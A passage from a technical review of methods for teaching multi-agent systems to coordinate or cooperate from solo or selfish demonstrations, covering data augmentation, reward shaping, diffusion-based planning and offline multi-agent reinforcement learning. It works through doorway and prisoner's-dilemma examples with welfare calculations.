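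Li and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running robots, with seven synthetic samples for every real one. Given a single expert trajectory, the learner scored at best 5,345 on a four-legged robot, compared with the expert's 4,228, and 5,885 on a running robot, compared with 4,663. On a one-legged hopper, it barely passed the expert, with 3,441 against 3,402. The synthetic samples may not account for most of the improvement, because the method also replays the most informative samples more often. On a two-legged walker, the learner scored 4,557 with synthetic samples but no replay scheme, 4,907 with the replay scheme but no synthetic samples, and 5,743 with both.

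These robots outperformed their expert at the expert's own task, so the result may not carry over to learning cooperation from selfish demonstrations. The filter keeps samples that resemble what the expert did. Solo experts never wait at the door, so a sample of waiting should get a low score, and the filter would discard it even though it could prevent a jam.

Methods for repairing imperfect demonstrations have a similar limit. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) assume that human teachers make mistakes, such as overshooting a target, so their robot also considers actions close to the demonstrated ones. They reported that it learned better policies than the alternatives from real participants and from most kinds of simulated error. The exception was $\epsilon$-greedy error, where a competing method designed for that pattern sometimes did better. Considering nearby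 actions helps with mistakes like overshooting because the demonstrated movement is close to the right one, but a selfish expert in the prisoner's dilemma isn't trying to cooperate in the first place.

The generator can be a language model that learns nothing from the expert. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), a language model writes the demonstrations. The method estimates how often each action occurs in each state and trains a policy to match those frequencies. The demonstrations must cover every state the policy might reach; where they don't, the paper suggests starting with reinforcement learning. A language model prompted to describe how a considerate person would behave at a narrow door could presumably write many samples of waiting. The selfish recordings would still teach the learner how to walk and where the door is, but its consideration for others would come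 from the language model and the prompt. This is fine as long as nobody claims that the cooperation came from the selfish data.

### Showing the learner what to avoid

It is often easier to say what an agent shouldn't do than what it should. Liu, Yan and Alahi (2020), in *Social NCE*, use this idea to train robots that move through crowds. Recordings of people walking safely contain almost no collisions or near misses, so a learner gets little information about where safe movement becomes unsafe. *Social NCE* generates the missing negative examples from the rule that two people can't occupy the same place at the same time.

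For each moment in a recording, they look up to four time steps ahead. The positive example is the place where the expert actually went. The negative examples are eight points around each neighbour's future position, so a robot among five pedestrians gets 40 of them per future step. One network turns the recent history into a vector $q$, and another turns each possible future position into a vector $k$. The added training loss is

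$$L_{\text{social}} = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(q \cdot k^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{n} \exp(q \cdot k_n^{-}/\tau)},$$

where $k^+$ stands for the positive example, the $k_n^-$ stand for the negatives, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when $q$ lies close to where the expert went and far from the places next to other people. The robot still learns its actions by copying the expert. The extra loss pushes the network to represent the scene in a way that makes potential collisions easy to recognise.

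Liu and colleagues trained clones on 5,000 simulated episodes, with another trained program as the expert. Plain cloning collided in 11.11% of tests, and adding the negative examples lowered this to 3.40%. Travel time stayed at 10.3 seconds, so the robot didn't avoid collisions by slowing down. With only 2,000 demonstrations, plain cloning collided in 29% of tests, while cloning with the negative examples did about as well as plain cloning did with 5,000.

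The collision rate depended heavily on where the negative examples were placed. Placing them at random raised it to 18.60%, probably because many landed on good paths. Examples one time step ahead made no difference (11.24%), presumably because a robot gains little from recognising a collision when it is too late to turn. Examples three steps ahead cut the rate to 5.83%, and combining all four horizons gave the best result.

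This counts as an improvement in coordination, because a well-informed, self-interested agent would do the same. The robot's score in these experiments includes a penalty of 0.25 for a collision and a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, so even a selfish robot has reason to keep clear of people. The clone's average reward came close to the expert's, which suggests that the negative examples helped it recover skills the expert already had.

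A negative example for the doorway would show both agents in the door at once. It would rule out the jam, where total welfare is 4, but it wouldn't show who should go first. If both agents respond by waiting, welfare rises to 10, still well short of 18. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone could mark defection as the behavior to avoid, but no physical fact would justify that choice the way body size justifies keeping people apart in a doorway.

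### What makes the new sample better?

Every version of the procedure needs a standard for preferring the new action to the recorded one. The standard could be a hand-written social rule, a score for the joint outcome, or the partner's inferred goal. These three lead to quite different results at the doorway. The table assumes that the clones have learned only from the accepted samples.

| Standard | Behaviour of two clones | Average welfare |
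|---|---|---|
| Rule: wait if someone is coming | both wait | 10 |
| Rule: the right-hand agent waits | one goes, one waits | 18 |
| Joint score, without recording each agent's side | each waits half the time | 12.5 |
| Joint score, with sides recorded and one order chosen | one goes, one waits | 18 |
| Partner's goal, assuming the partner keeps going | both wait | 10 |

A hand-written rule is easy to apply and inspect, and once someone has written it, it requires no knowledge of anybody's rewards. Its quality depends entirely on the writer. Under the rule "Wait if someone is coming", two agents approaching a door from opposite sides would both wait, and neither would go through. A rule also applies in situations where it makes no sense. At a door wide enough for two, both rules in the table would make an agent wait unnecessarily.

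A joint score measures how well the agents did together. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind et al., 2024) scores whole group trajectories this way, for instance by counting the incidents among a set of vehicles. In the door example, summing the rewards correctly picks out the two outcomes worth 18. But because these outcomes tie, the filter may accept equal numbers of samples with each agent going first. If it does, and the samples don't record the sides, the clones choose at random, as they did with the swapped recordings, even though every accepted sample shows perfect coordination.

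In the prisoner's dilemma, the cutoff also matters. A filter that accepts anything better than mutual defection, which has a total welfare of 2, will accept both mutual cooperation, worth 6, and outcomes in which one agent exploits the other, worth 5. If the three better outcomes are equally common in the accepted data, each clone cooperates two thirds of the time and average welfare is about 5.1. Accepting only mutual cooperation would raise it to 6. Either way, the designer needs to know every agent's rewards, and because the filter checks only their total, it would treat a split of 18 and 0 the same as one of 10 and 8.

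Judging a sample by the partner's goal requires less from the designer, who can infer that goal from the partner's behaviour. Someone who always walks through a door evidently wants to reach the other side. If the partner is about to go, waiting raises the partner's reward from 2 to 10, so waiting is better by this standard. But each agent's samples are based on a partner who keeps going, as in the solo recordings, so both agents learn to wait. Someone has to judge the two changes together to notice this problem.

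The recordings may also not be enough to infer the goal. For instance, constant defection is consistent with both the prisoner's dilemma and the independent game, where cooperating helps nobody. If the partner is spiteful, inferring its goal correctly makes the outcome worse, because helping it reach that goal means accepting the loss it wants to inflict.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that estimates effects on others by imagining them from its own experience and taking the other agent's perspective. This should work best when the others resemble the agent. The method also builds concern for others into the agent's motivation, which the augmentation approach was supposed to avoid, but the same estimates could in principle be used to label training samples.

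An agent trained to help a partner can still fail to do so because of small choices in its training setup. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) includes a situation much like the doorway game. Under good settings, the helper learned to operate a switch that opened a door for another agent and to stay out of that agent's way. Under poor settings, it left the door closed or blocked the other agent's path by standing in the entrance to a hallway. These agents learned without demonstrations, so the result doesn't test augmentation, but it is a reason to check a standard by how the trained agents behave.

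Social dilemmas also raise a problem of circularity. If a designer keeps only samples in which agents cooperate, the clone will cooperate, and the experiment will have shown only that cloning works. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tries to avoid this by deliberately not using a hard filter on players' actions when it selects training data for language models. Six models played a three-player public goods game, in which each player decides what to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. A keyword search kept the written reasoning that mentioned things like the future or mutual benefit, discarding about 28%. Another language model then scored 12,000 of the remaining texts for how forward-looking, coherent and specific to the game's history they were.

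Selecting demonstrations by their reasoning is a better test than selecting them by their actions, because the learner has to get from the reasoning to cooperation by itself. The test is still partly circular, since a player who writes about mutual benefit is probably more likely to contribute. It also requires written reasoning in the data, which a recording of someone walking through a door doesn't provide.

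### How many samples, and in which situations?

Suppose the designer has settled on waiting as the better action at the door and now has to decide how many samples to add. The following calculation is an illustration using the doorway game and comes from no experiment. The training set contains 100 samples of going. The designer adds $m$ samples of waiting in the same situation, described simply as "at the door". The clone then waits with probability

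$$p = \frac{m}{100 + m}.$$

Two copies of this clone meet and choose independently. Both go with probability $(1-p)^2$, one goes and one waits with probability $2p(1-p)$, and both wait with probability $p^2$. Weighting the welfare of each outcome by its probability gives

$$W(p) = 4(1-p)^2 + 18 \cdot 2p(1-p) + 10p^2 = 4 + 28p - 22p^2.$$

| Added samples of waiting | Chance of waiting | Average welfare |
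|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| 175 | 0.64 | 12.9 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 12.3 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 11.4 |

The first 50 samples nearly triple welfare by preventing most jams. After 175 samples, welfare falls towards 10 because the clones increasingly wait for each other. Welfare peaks at about 12.9, when $p = 28/44 = 7/11$. No number of samples can raise it higher, because the clones have no way to settle which of them should wait.

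The best mixture also isn't stable. When the other agent waits with probability $p$, going earns $2 + 8p$ on average and waiting earns $8 - 3p$. At $p = 7/11$, going earns about 7.1 and waiting about 6.1, so an agent that always goes earns more than one that keeps to the mixture, which earns about 6.5. Going and waiting earn the same only at $p = 6/11$, which takes 120 added samples and gives a welfare of 12.7. A designer who wants clones that nobody can exploit should add fewer samples than one who wants the highest welfare, though the difference is small in the door example.

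Adding the agent's side to the description removes the earlier ceiling on average welfare. If the left-hand agent keeps its samples of going, and the right-hand agent gets 100 samples of going and $m$ of waiting, only the right-hand agent changes its behaviour. Average welfare is then $4(1-p) + 18p = 4 + 14p$. It is again 12.9 with 175 samples of waiting, but rises to 16.6 with 900 and approaches 18 as $m$ grows.

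The old samples of going keep this low because they come from experts who were alone. If the description also includes whether another agent is coming, the generated samples count as a separate situation, where the solo recordings no longer outnumber them. A clone that simply counts can then reach 18 with two samples, one showing the left-hand agent going and one showing the right-hand agent waiting, which is more than it can achieve with 175 samples that lack this information. A neural network would need more than two, since it also generalises from the hundred similar scenes in which the expert went ahead.

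A better description doesn't help in the same way in the prisoner's dilemma, because the agents there aren't short of information. Suppose a designer adds $m$ samples of cooperation to 100 samples of defection, so that a clone cooperates with probability $q = m/(100+m)$. Welfare between two copies is

$$2(1-q)^2 + 5 \cdot 2q(1-q) + 6q^2 = 2 + 6q - 2q^2,$$

which rises all the way to 6 as $q$ approaches 1. There is no point at which further samples start to reduce welfare, but every one of them makes the clones easier to exploit. An agent that switches to constant defection against such a clone gains $q + q^2$. With 100 added samples, that is 0.75, and for a clone that always cooperates, it is 2.

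The clone does even worse against the expert it learned from. The expert always defects, so the clone earns $1 - q$ and the expert earns $1 + 4q$. With 100 added samples, the clone's reward falls from 1 to 0.5, while the expert's rises from 1 to 3.

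## Can demonstrations recorded alone be combined into teamwork?

Several methods have turned solo demonstrations into teamwork, but each needed something besides the recordings, such as a reward for the team's success or a hand-written penalty for collisions.

Solo recordings take little effort to produce. Yu and colleagues made theirs by training a program on each agent's own task, which took about two hours per task. Agents of the same type can share one set of recordings.

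### Why separate recordings conflict

Two flawless solo recordings can still be incompatible. In an example from Yu and colleagues, two agents must swap places by taking one of two equally good paths around a danger zone. An expert recorded alone has no reason to prefer either path, so its recordings may contain both. If each clone picks a path at random, the two choose the same one half the time and meet head-on. Experts who had trained together would have settled on one path each.

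An action that works alone can also fail when a teammate is in the way. Some actions that a team needs, such as holding a door open or stepping aside, never occur in a solo recording because they have no point without a teammate.

Experts' demonstrations can conflict even when none of the experts is selfish. Yu and colleagues also used demonstrations from two combat tasks in the video game StarCraft, where every expert was trying to win for its team. An existing method called DM² learned well from experts who had trained together, but in one of the tasks it almost never won when the experts had trained in separate teams before being put together.

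### How PegMARL uses solo demonstrations

Yu and colleagues' own method is personalized expert-guided multi-agent reinforcement learning, or PegMARL. Its agents practise together and earn the team's reward. They also earn a bonus for doing what their solo expert did, as long as the action has the effect it had for the expert. Each round of training goes like this:

1. The agents act together using their current policies. For each agent $i$, the algorithm stores its situation $s_i$, its action $a_i$ and its next situation $s_i'$.
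2. A classifier called the behaviour discriminator, $D(s_i, a_i)$, learns to tell the expert's situation-action pairs from those in the practice data. Its output is close to 1 when a pair looks like the expert's.
3. Another classifier, the transition discriminator $\bar D(s_i, a_i, s_i')$, does the same but also sees what happened next. Its output is low when a familiar action led somewhere unfamiliar.
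4. The algorithm computes a reshaped reward for each agent and updates the agent's policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The reshaped reward is

$$\hat r_i = r - \eta\, \bar D(s_i, a_i, s_i')\, \log\big(1 - D(s_i, a_i)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward that all the agents share and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. Because $D$ lies between 0 and 1, the logarithm is negative and the bonus is positive. It grows as the action looks more like the expert's. Yu and colleagues describe the behaviour discriminator as also giving negative incentives for departing from the demonstration, but in this formula an agent that departs from it only misses out on the bonus.

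Suppose an agent at the narrow door goes, as its solo expert did, and $D = 0.9$. If the other agent waits, the first one gets through just as its expert did, so $\bar D$ might also be 0.9. With $\eta = 0.05$, the value used in the gridworld experiments, the bonus is about 0.10. If both agents go and jam, neither ends up where its expert did. If $\bar D$ is then 0.1, the bonus falls to about 0.01.

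The transition discriminator thus stops encouraging the agents to barge in, but it doesn't encourage them to wait, since no solo expert ever waited. They have to learn to wait from $r$. If $r$ is the welfare of both agents, waiting while the other goes raises it from 4 to 18, a gain far larger than any likely bonus.

The shared reward would also change how the agents behave in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent rewarded with total welfare gets 6 for cooperating with a cooperator and 5 for defecting against one. Against a defector, it gets 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. It therefore cooperates either way, unless the bonus for copying a selfish expert is worth more than 1. Yu and colleagues didn't test a social dilemma, but PegMARL would probably produce cooperation in this one, because the designer would have replaced each agent's own reward with the group's. If each agent kept its own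 reward, it would still defect, and the bonus would only reinforce that.

### What the agents learned

Yu and colleagues tested PegMARL in two kinds of gridworld, where agents move one square at a time. In the lava world, agents go around a six-by-six pool of lava to reach diagonally opposite positions, and the episode ends if any of them steps in the lava. In the door world, one agent must stand on a particular square to hold a door open for the other. In the harder version, the first agent must then leave that square to let the other past. The reward for success is slightly less than 10, depending on how long it takes, and each collision subtracts 1.

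The comparison included three methods that each lack part of PegMARL. MAPPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses no demonstrations. MAGAIL, the adversarial method of Song and colleagues, uses the demonstrations but no reward from the environment. DM² uses both but has no transition discriminator. Yu and colleagues adapted MAGAIL and DM² to work with solo demonstrations and ran every method from ten random starting points.

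| Method | Solo demonstrations | Team reward | Transition check | Lava world | Harder door world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | no | yes | no | learned nothing useful | failed |
| MAGAIL | yes | no | no | frequent collisions | failed |
| DM² | yes | yes | no | learned, but more slowly in larger teams | learned |
| PegMARL | yes | yes | yes | learned well at every team size | learned fastest |

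Comparing MAGAIL with DM² isolates the effect of the team reward. Both train by acting in the environment and try to match the solo experts, but only DM² is also rewarded for the team's success. MAGAIL failed even in the easier door world, where the agents could succeed largely by following their demonstrations. The helper didn't learn to stay on its square because the demonstrations only showed it how to get there.

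MAPPO's failures show that the team reward isn't enough either. Agents that start by moving at random seldom succeed in these worlds, so they get little reward to learn from. The solo demonstrations lead them towards the goals. A fifth method, ATA, redistributes the team reward without using demonstrations. It found a mediocre solution with two agents in the lava world and did much worse with more.

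PegMARL didn't need good demonstrations. Yu and colleagues report that, in one set of tests, it learned near-optimal policies from solo experts that earned rewards of 4.0 to 4.8 per episode, about half what the best experts earned.

PegMARL also worked in a continuous world, where two agents had to get around a wall to occupy two landmarks. Each agent saw only part of the scene, and its solo demonstrations showed an expert going to either landmark. In StarCraft, when the experts came from separate teams, DM² collapsed but PegMARL slowed only slightly. Yu and colleagues present most of these comparisons as learning curves rather than final scores, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences. They expect PegMARL to struggle with tasks that require constant teamwork, such as several robots lifting an object together, and they have no proof that its training converges.

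### What if there are only recordings?

PegMARL reshapes rewards during live practice rather than adding samples to a fixed dataset, so its success doesn't directly show whether data augmentation works.

The paper does suggest that a method with only recordings would lack the failed moves that come from joint practice, from which the transition discriminator could learn that an action no longer works. A learned simulator might provide them. But MAGAIL's agents also practised together and still collided, so simulated practice would also need some way to score how well the team did.

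Peters, Ferranti and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Diffusion*, work out how much of the coordination can come from solo data and how much has to come from such a score. Their method, CoDi, trains a separate diffusion model on each agent's solo demonstrations. A user then writes a cost function $J$ that is high for bad joint behaviour, and CoDi combines the two:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)} \exp\left(-\frac{J(s, \mathbf{a})}{\lambda}\right) \prod_i p_i(a_i \mid s_i).$$

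Here $p_i$ is the policy learned from agent $i$'s solo recordings, a smaller $\lambda$ gives the cost more weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solo policies supply the candidate actions, and the cost function makes good combinations of them more likely.

Because the formula multiplies probabilities, an action with probability zero under the solo policy stays at zero whatever the cost function is. If the solo experts at the door always go, no cost function can make either agent wait. Suppose instead that each solo policy waits 10% of the time for some unrelated reason. If the two agents acted separately, they would jam 81% of the time. If the cost is minus the welfare and $\lambda = 2$, CoDi chooses one of the two good outcomes about 99.5% of the time. Average welfare is then 17.9, far above the 12.9 that clones could reach by choosing independently, because a central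 computer picks both actions together.

Peters and colleagues deliberately included the equivalent of waiting in their own solo data. They had two robot arms move a cube across a table too wide for either arm to reach across. Half of the solo demonstrations showed an arm picking up the cube, and the other half showed it returning to its home position to leave room for another arm. No other arm was there during recording, but the designers knew one would be later. A purely selfish expert would have had no reason to demonstrate leaving room.

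With 200 solo demonstrations, CoDi completed the task in 88% of simulated trials. A comparison method trained on joint demonstrations succeeded in 54% of trials with 200 demonstrations and 92% with 1,000. Solo data can therefore efficiently teach the physical skills, which take up most of a demonstration.

The coordination came mainly from the cost function. When Peters and colleagues removed the terms that depended on the other arm, both arms sometimes reached for the cube at once and collided. When they kept only the term for the cube's distance from its goal, CoDi's performance dropped substantially. The performance of a version trained on joint demonstrations did not, because those demonstrations already showed the arms coordinating. CoDi also runs a physics simulator to predict what each joint action would do, so it needs much more than recordings.

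*Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Diffusion Models* (Shaoul, Mishani and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to planning paths for dozens of simulated robots. Diffusion models trained on single-robot data generate possible movements, and a classical search algorithm rules out collisions. Peters and colleagues point out that it can't handle tasks where several robots affect the same object.

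Either method could generate data for augmentation. A designer could record the joint trajectories it produces, add them to the solo demonstrations and train separate policies on the combined data. Peters and colleagues leave training such policies to future work. If that training succeeded, the final learner would need no cost function, but the designer would still have used one to make the samples.

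### One robot at a time, with teammates present

The demonstrations discussed so far differ from team recordings in two ways, because the expert acts alone and pursues only its own goal. Demonstrations in Round-Robin Behavior Cloning, or R2BC (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025), are closer to team recordings. One person controls one robot at a time, but the other robots are present and moving, and the person is trying to get the whole team to succeed.

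The person controls the first robot for an episode while the others follow the policies they have learned so far, then takes control of the next robot. At regular intervals, every robot updates its policy by behavioural cloning on the episodes in which the person controlled it. At first, the other robots are clumsy and the person has to work around them. As their policies improve, the demonstrations come to resemble the teamwork that the robots will need.

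Mattson and colleagues compared R2BC with cloning from joint demonstrations on four simulated tasks for two or three robots, such as balancing a package on a beam and pushing a heavy object together. The demonstrator was a trained program that could easily control all the robots at once, but R2BC still matched or beat joint cloning on all four tasks. Mattson and colleagues think this is because near-perfect joint demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, whereas a clumsy teammate creates many. Part of the advantage may come from giving each robot its own policy, since joint cloning also improved markedly on two of the tasks when it did this instead of using one central network.

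With human demonstrators and real robots, R2BC scored 3.25 times as high as joint cloning on a navigation task and 5.9 times as high on a block-pushing task. Each comparison used only five starting positions, and the navigation result was statistically significant only when a supervisor could step in briefly during the trial ($p = 0.077$ without a supervisor). The person recording the joint demonstrations had to steer three robots with two game controllers, sometimes laying the controllers flat and working the sticks with both hands, so the ratios partly reflect how hard it is for one person to record a team.

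In *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026), R2BC's clones completed the balancing task 29% of the time, compared with 37% for the demonstrator. Letting the robots practise with a team reward, while the cloned policies kept suggesting actions, raised the success rate to 42%. A reinforcement learner that only had the same recordings in its memory never succeeded. That is a reason for caution about data augmentation, although that learner had to discover good actions from a rare reward rather than copy the recordings.

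### Separating solo recording from selfish aims

Two comparisons show that recording without realistic teammates hurts results even when the demonstrator wants the team to succeed. Mattson and colleagues tested versions of R2BC in which the other robots either stood still or moved at random throughout the recording. The demonstrator's aim was the same, but the results became unreliable and varied widely between tasks. These versions also left out R2BC's updates to the robots' policies between demonstrations, which are part of what makes its teammates realistic.

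The other comparison comes from *Robots that Collaborate* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained pairs of two-armed mobile robots to spread tablecloths, collect laundry and carry a painting. In its staged method, an operator first teaches robot A with a compliant human holding the other end, then teaches robot B alongside the trained robot A, and finally corrects A where the two still fail together. A baseline trained each robot on separately collected demonstrations. Both methods used 80 recordings per robot. The staged method did better on task success, timing and waiting for a delayed partner. The separately trained robots could handle the objects, but each tended to carry on at its own pace when the other fell behind.

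Qiu and colleagues also augmented the data in the first stage by altering the human helper's appearance in the recorded images, so that robot A wouldn't depend on seeing a person. This helps robot A ignore who its partner is, but it adds no examples of how a robot partner behaves, so the later stages were necessary.

None of these experiments used a selfish demonstrator with teammates present, but the two small games show what to expect. Suppose a person controls agent A while agent B follows its initial policy of always going or always defecting. A learns from that demonstration before the person takes control of B.

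| Demonstrator | Doorway | Welfare | Prisoner's dilemma | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | A waits, B goes | 18 | both defect | 2 |
| Team-minded | A waits, B goes | 18 | both cooperate | 6 |

At the door, a self-interested person controlling A waits for B, and A learns to wait. When the same person then controls B, A waits, so B goes. Teaching the agents in turn settles who goes first, which adding identical samples of waiting to both agents' data could not do. But if both agents learned only after the person had controlled each once, both would learn to wait.

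In the prisoner's dilemma, the self-interested person defects with A and then with B, even when a partner is present and responding. The demonstrator's aim is therefore decisive in the dilemma, although it makes no difference at the door once a teammate is there. R2BC's good results come from tasks in which all the robots share one reward, so they are evidence about missing teammates but provide little evidence about selfish aims.

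## Can a learned simulator supply the missing joint experience?

A simulator learned from recordings can give agents the joint practice that the recordings lack. In several experiments, agents trained this way learned to coordinate where other methods failed. But those experiments used data that covered all the agents' actions together, and they gave every agent the same reward. They tested coordination problems, and none started from selfish demonstrations.

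### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the environment. Each entry holds a situation, everyone's actions, the reward that followed and the next situation. Because the data include rewards, the learner can favour the actions that worked best and outperform whoever produced the recordings, which behavioural cloning doesn't attempt. The main danger is overestimating the value of actions that the data don't contain, because the learner can't try them and correct the error. Most methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or deliberately underrate unfamiliar actions.

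Several agents learning this way face a further difficulty, which *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (Barde, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) divides into two parts. Strategy agreement means settling on the same plan when several are equally good. Strategy fine-tuning means adjusting to one another while carrying it out. Agents that practise together manage both by trial and error, since each one experiences the changes in the others and responds. They can't do this with a fixed dataset, because the other agents' behaviour in it never changes.

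Barde and colleagues' simplest test is the iterated coordination game. Two agents each choose left or right, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The three datasets differ only in how often each recorded agent went right.

| Dataset | Agent 1 goes right | Agent 2 goes right | Average score in the data | Separate clones | MAIQL | MOMA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 75% | 75% | 0.623 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
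| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 0.502 | 0.55 | coordinated | 1 |
| Unfavourable | 25% | 75% | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MAIQL is an offline method whose agents share an estimate of the team's value during training but act separately afterwards. MOMA-PPO, Barde and colleagues' method, trains the agents in a learned simulator. The clones score 0 on the unfavourable data, worse than the recordings, because the test uses each agent's most probable action, which is always left for agent 1 and always right for agent 2.

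All three datasets contain enough matches and mismatches to reveal the rewards. A single controller choosing both actions scored 1 every time, so the separate agents lack a way to pick the same side. Barde and colleagues suspect that small numerical errors broke the tie for MAIQL on the neutral data. They think the pressure to stay close to recorded behaviour was too strong on the unfavourable data.

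A short calculation shows how learning from recorded partners can fail here even without that pressure. If the agents go right with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q),$$

which changes at the rate $2q - 1$ as $p$ increases. Agent 1 should therefore go right more often whenever agent 2 goes right more than half the time. In the unfavourable data, agent 2 goes right 75% of the time, so agent 1 learns to go right. Agent 1 goes right only 25% of the time, so agent 2 learns to go left. They have swapped sides and still never match. If each had responded to the other's current behaviour, both would first have moved towards 50%, and from there any chance lean by one agent would have drawn the other the same way.

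### Practising inside a learned model

MOMA-PPO lets agents respond to one another's current behaviour without touching the real environment. It works like this:

1. Train seven neural networks on the dataset. Given the current state and everyone's actions, each predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. Keep the five most accurate.
2. Start from a recorded state. The agents choose actions using their current policies, the networks predict the result, and this repeats for a limited number of steps.
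3. Measure uncertainty by how much the five predictions differ. Lower the reward where they differ, and cut the episode short if the difference passes a threshold.
4. Keep the predicted states and rewards within the range found in the dataset.
5. Update the policies by ordinary reinforcement learning on these episodes, then generate new episodes with the updated policies.

The reward used for training is

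$$\tilde r = \bar r - \lambda_r\,\epsilon_r - \lambda_g\,\epsilon_g,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average predicted reward, $\epsilon_r$ measures disagreement about the reward, $\epsilon_g$ measures disagreement about the reward and next state together, and the two $\lambda$s set the size of the penalties. Without some such restraint, agents can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, collecting rewards that don't exist in the real environment. The limits on predicted states matter too. When Barde and colleagues removed them, the predicted values exploded after a few steps.

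MOMA-PPO was also tested on simulated robots whose parts are controlled by different agents. In one task, two agents each control one joint of an arm that reaches for a target. Half of the recordings came from teams that bent the arm clockwise and half from teams that bent it the other way, so two agents copying different teams would work against each other. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the experts' average is 1. When both agents saw everything, agents trained separately to copy the recordings scored 1.02 and MOMA-PPO scored 1.07. When only one agent saw the target, the copying agents fell to 0.84 and MOMA-PPO scored 1.00. Simulated practice helped more when the agents had less information, perhaps because an agent that sees the whole scene can adapt to its partner as it acts.

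The second robot has four legs, each controlled by a separate agent. In the harder version, only one agent sees which way the body is facing, so it has to steer for the rest. With recordings of moderately skilled behaviour, MOMA-PPO scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.22. Teams trained by the other methods ran in circles. With expert recordings, however, MOMA-PPO scored only 0.18, compared with 0.42 with recordings of random movement. Barde and colleagues conclude that when a team has to adapt the recorded behaviour, recordings that cover a wide range of behaviour may be more useful than skilled ones. Each of these robot scores averages only three training runs, but the drop with expert data is large. That is a problem for anyone starting from skilled selfish experts, who rarely do anything unusual.

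More experience doesn't help every learner. Barde and colleagues trained MAIQL on extra episodes from the true simulator after its offline training, and its performance fell on five of the eight four-legged tasks. They suspect that an algorithm designed for fixed data becomes unstable when the data keep changing.

### Partners who never respond

Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, trace coordination failure to a step that many offline algorithms share. To improve one agent's policy, the algorithm takes that agent's action from its current policy and the partners' actions from the dataset. Tilbury and colleagues call this "best response under data" and study it in polynomial games, where two agents each choose a number and a formula gives their shared reward.

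In the simplest interesting case, the reward is the product of the two agents' actions, $R = a_x a_y$, so the agents do well when their signs agree. To improve the reward, they should move in the direction $(a_y, a_x)$, each towards its partner's sign. Learning from recorded partners replaces these current actions with averages from the data, $(\bar a_y, \bar a_x)$. In one experiment, the recorded actions were spread evenly between −1 and 1, with averages of −0.02 for agent $x$ and 0.04 for agent $y$. Because of these small biases, agent $x$ moved up and agent $y$ moved down from all three starting points, and they ended with opposite signs and a low reward.

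This is the left-or-right game in another form. If $a_x = 2p - 1$ and $a_y = 2q - 1$ describe how strongly each agent leans right, the expected reward in that game is $(1 + a_x a_y)/2$.

A dataset with suitable averages would fix the product game. Tilbury and colleagues' Twin Peaks game is harder to fix:

$$R = -A(a_x^2 + a_y^2) - B(a_x a_y)^2 + C a_x a_y.$$

With $A = 1$, $B = 4$ and $C = 5$, the reward is highest when both agents choose about 0.61 or both choose about −0.61. An agent that learns from recorded partners ends up at

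$$a_x^* = \frac{C}{2}\cdot\frac{\bar a_y}{A + B\,m_y},$$

where $m_y$ is the average of the squares of the partner's recorded actions. It equals the square of their average plus the square of their standard deviation, so it grows as the actions spread out. The table applies this formula to recordings centred exactly on the positive peak, where both agents choose 0.61, with the same spread (standard deviation) for both.

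| Spread of the recorded actions | Action each agent learns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

More varied data makes the result worse because the middle term of the reward penalises large actions by either agent. Each agent sees its partner take extreme actions in the recordings, so it chooses actions closer to zero to reduce the penalty, even though the partner it will meet no longer takes extreme actions. If the recorded actions centre on zero, both agents learn to choose zero, however much data there is.

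This is consistent with Barde and colleagues' finding that wide coverage helps. A simulator needs data on many combinations of actions to predict their results, but an agent that mistakes those combinations for its partner's current behaviour prepares for the wrong partner.

Tilbury and colleagues propose choosing recorded samples that resemble what the agents are doing now. Their method, proximal joint-action prioritisation, gives each recorded sample the priority

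$$\rho = \max\big(e^{-\alpha d^2},\, \epsilon\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the recorded joint action and the one the current policies would choose. A larger $\alpha$ makes priority fall faster with distance, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps distant samples from disappearing altogether. As the policies change, so do the priorities. In Twin Peaks, this found the best joint action for every spread they tried. They also report that it helped two agents controlling a simulated running robot. A good measure of distance is harder to find in such tasks, and the games themselves have only two agents, one step and a known reward function. The method also only reorders existing samples, so it has nothing to offer when no recorded action resembles the one the agents need.

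### Generating joint episodes

Newer methods generate samples instead of reordering them. Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, train a diffusion model on whole joint episodes and steer it towards episodes that the current policies would produce. (The name resembles CoDA, the method for splicing recordings, but the two are different.) The generated episodes $\tau$ follow

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p_{\text{data}}(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_t \log \pi(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{o}_t)\Big),$$

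where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution learned from the recordings, $\pi$ is the agents' current joint policy, $\mathbf{o}_t$ is what they observe at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering.

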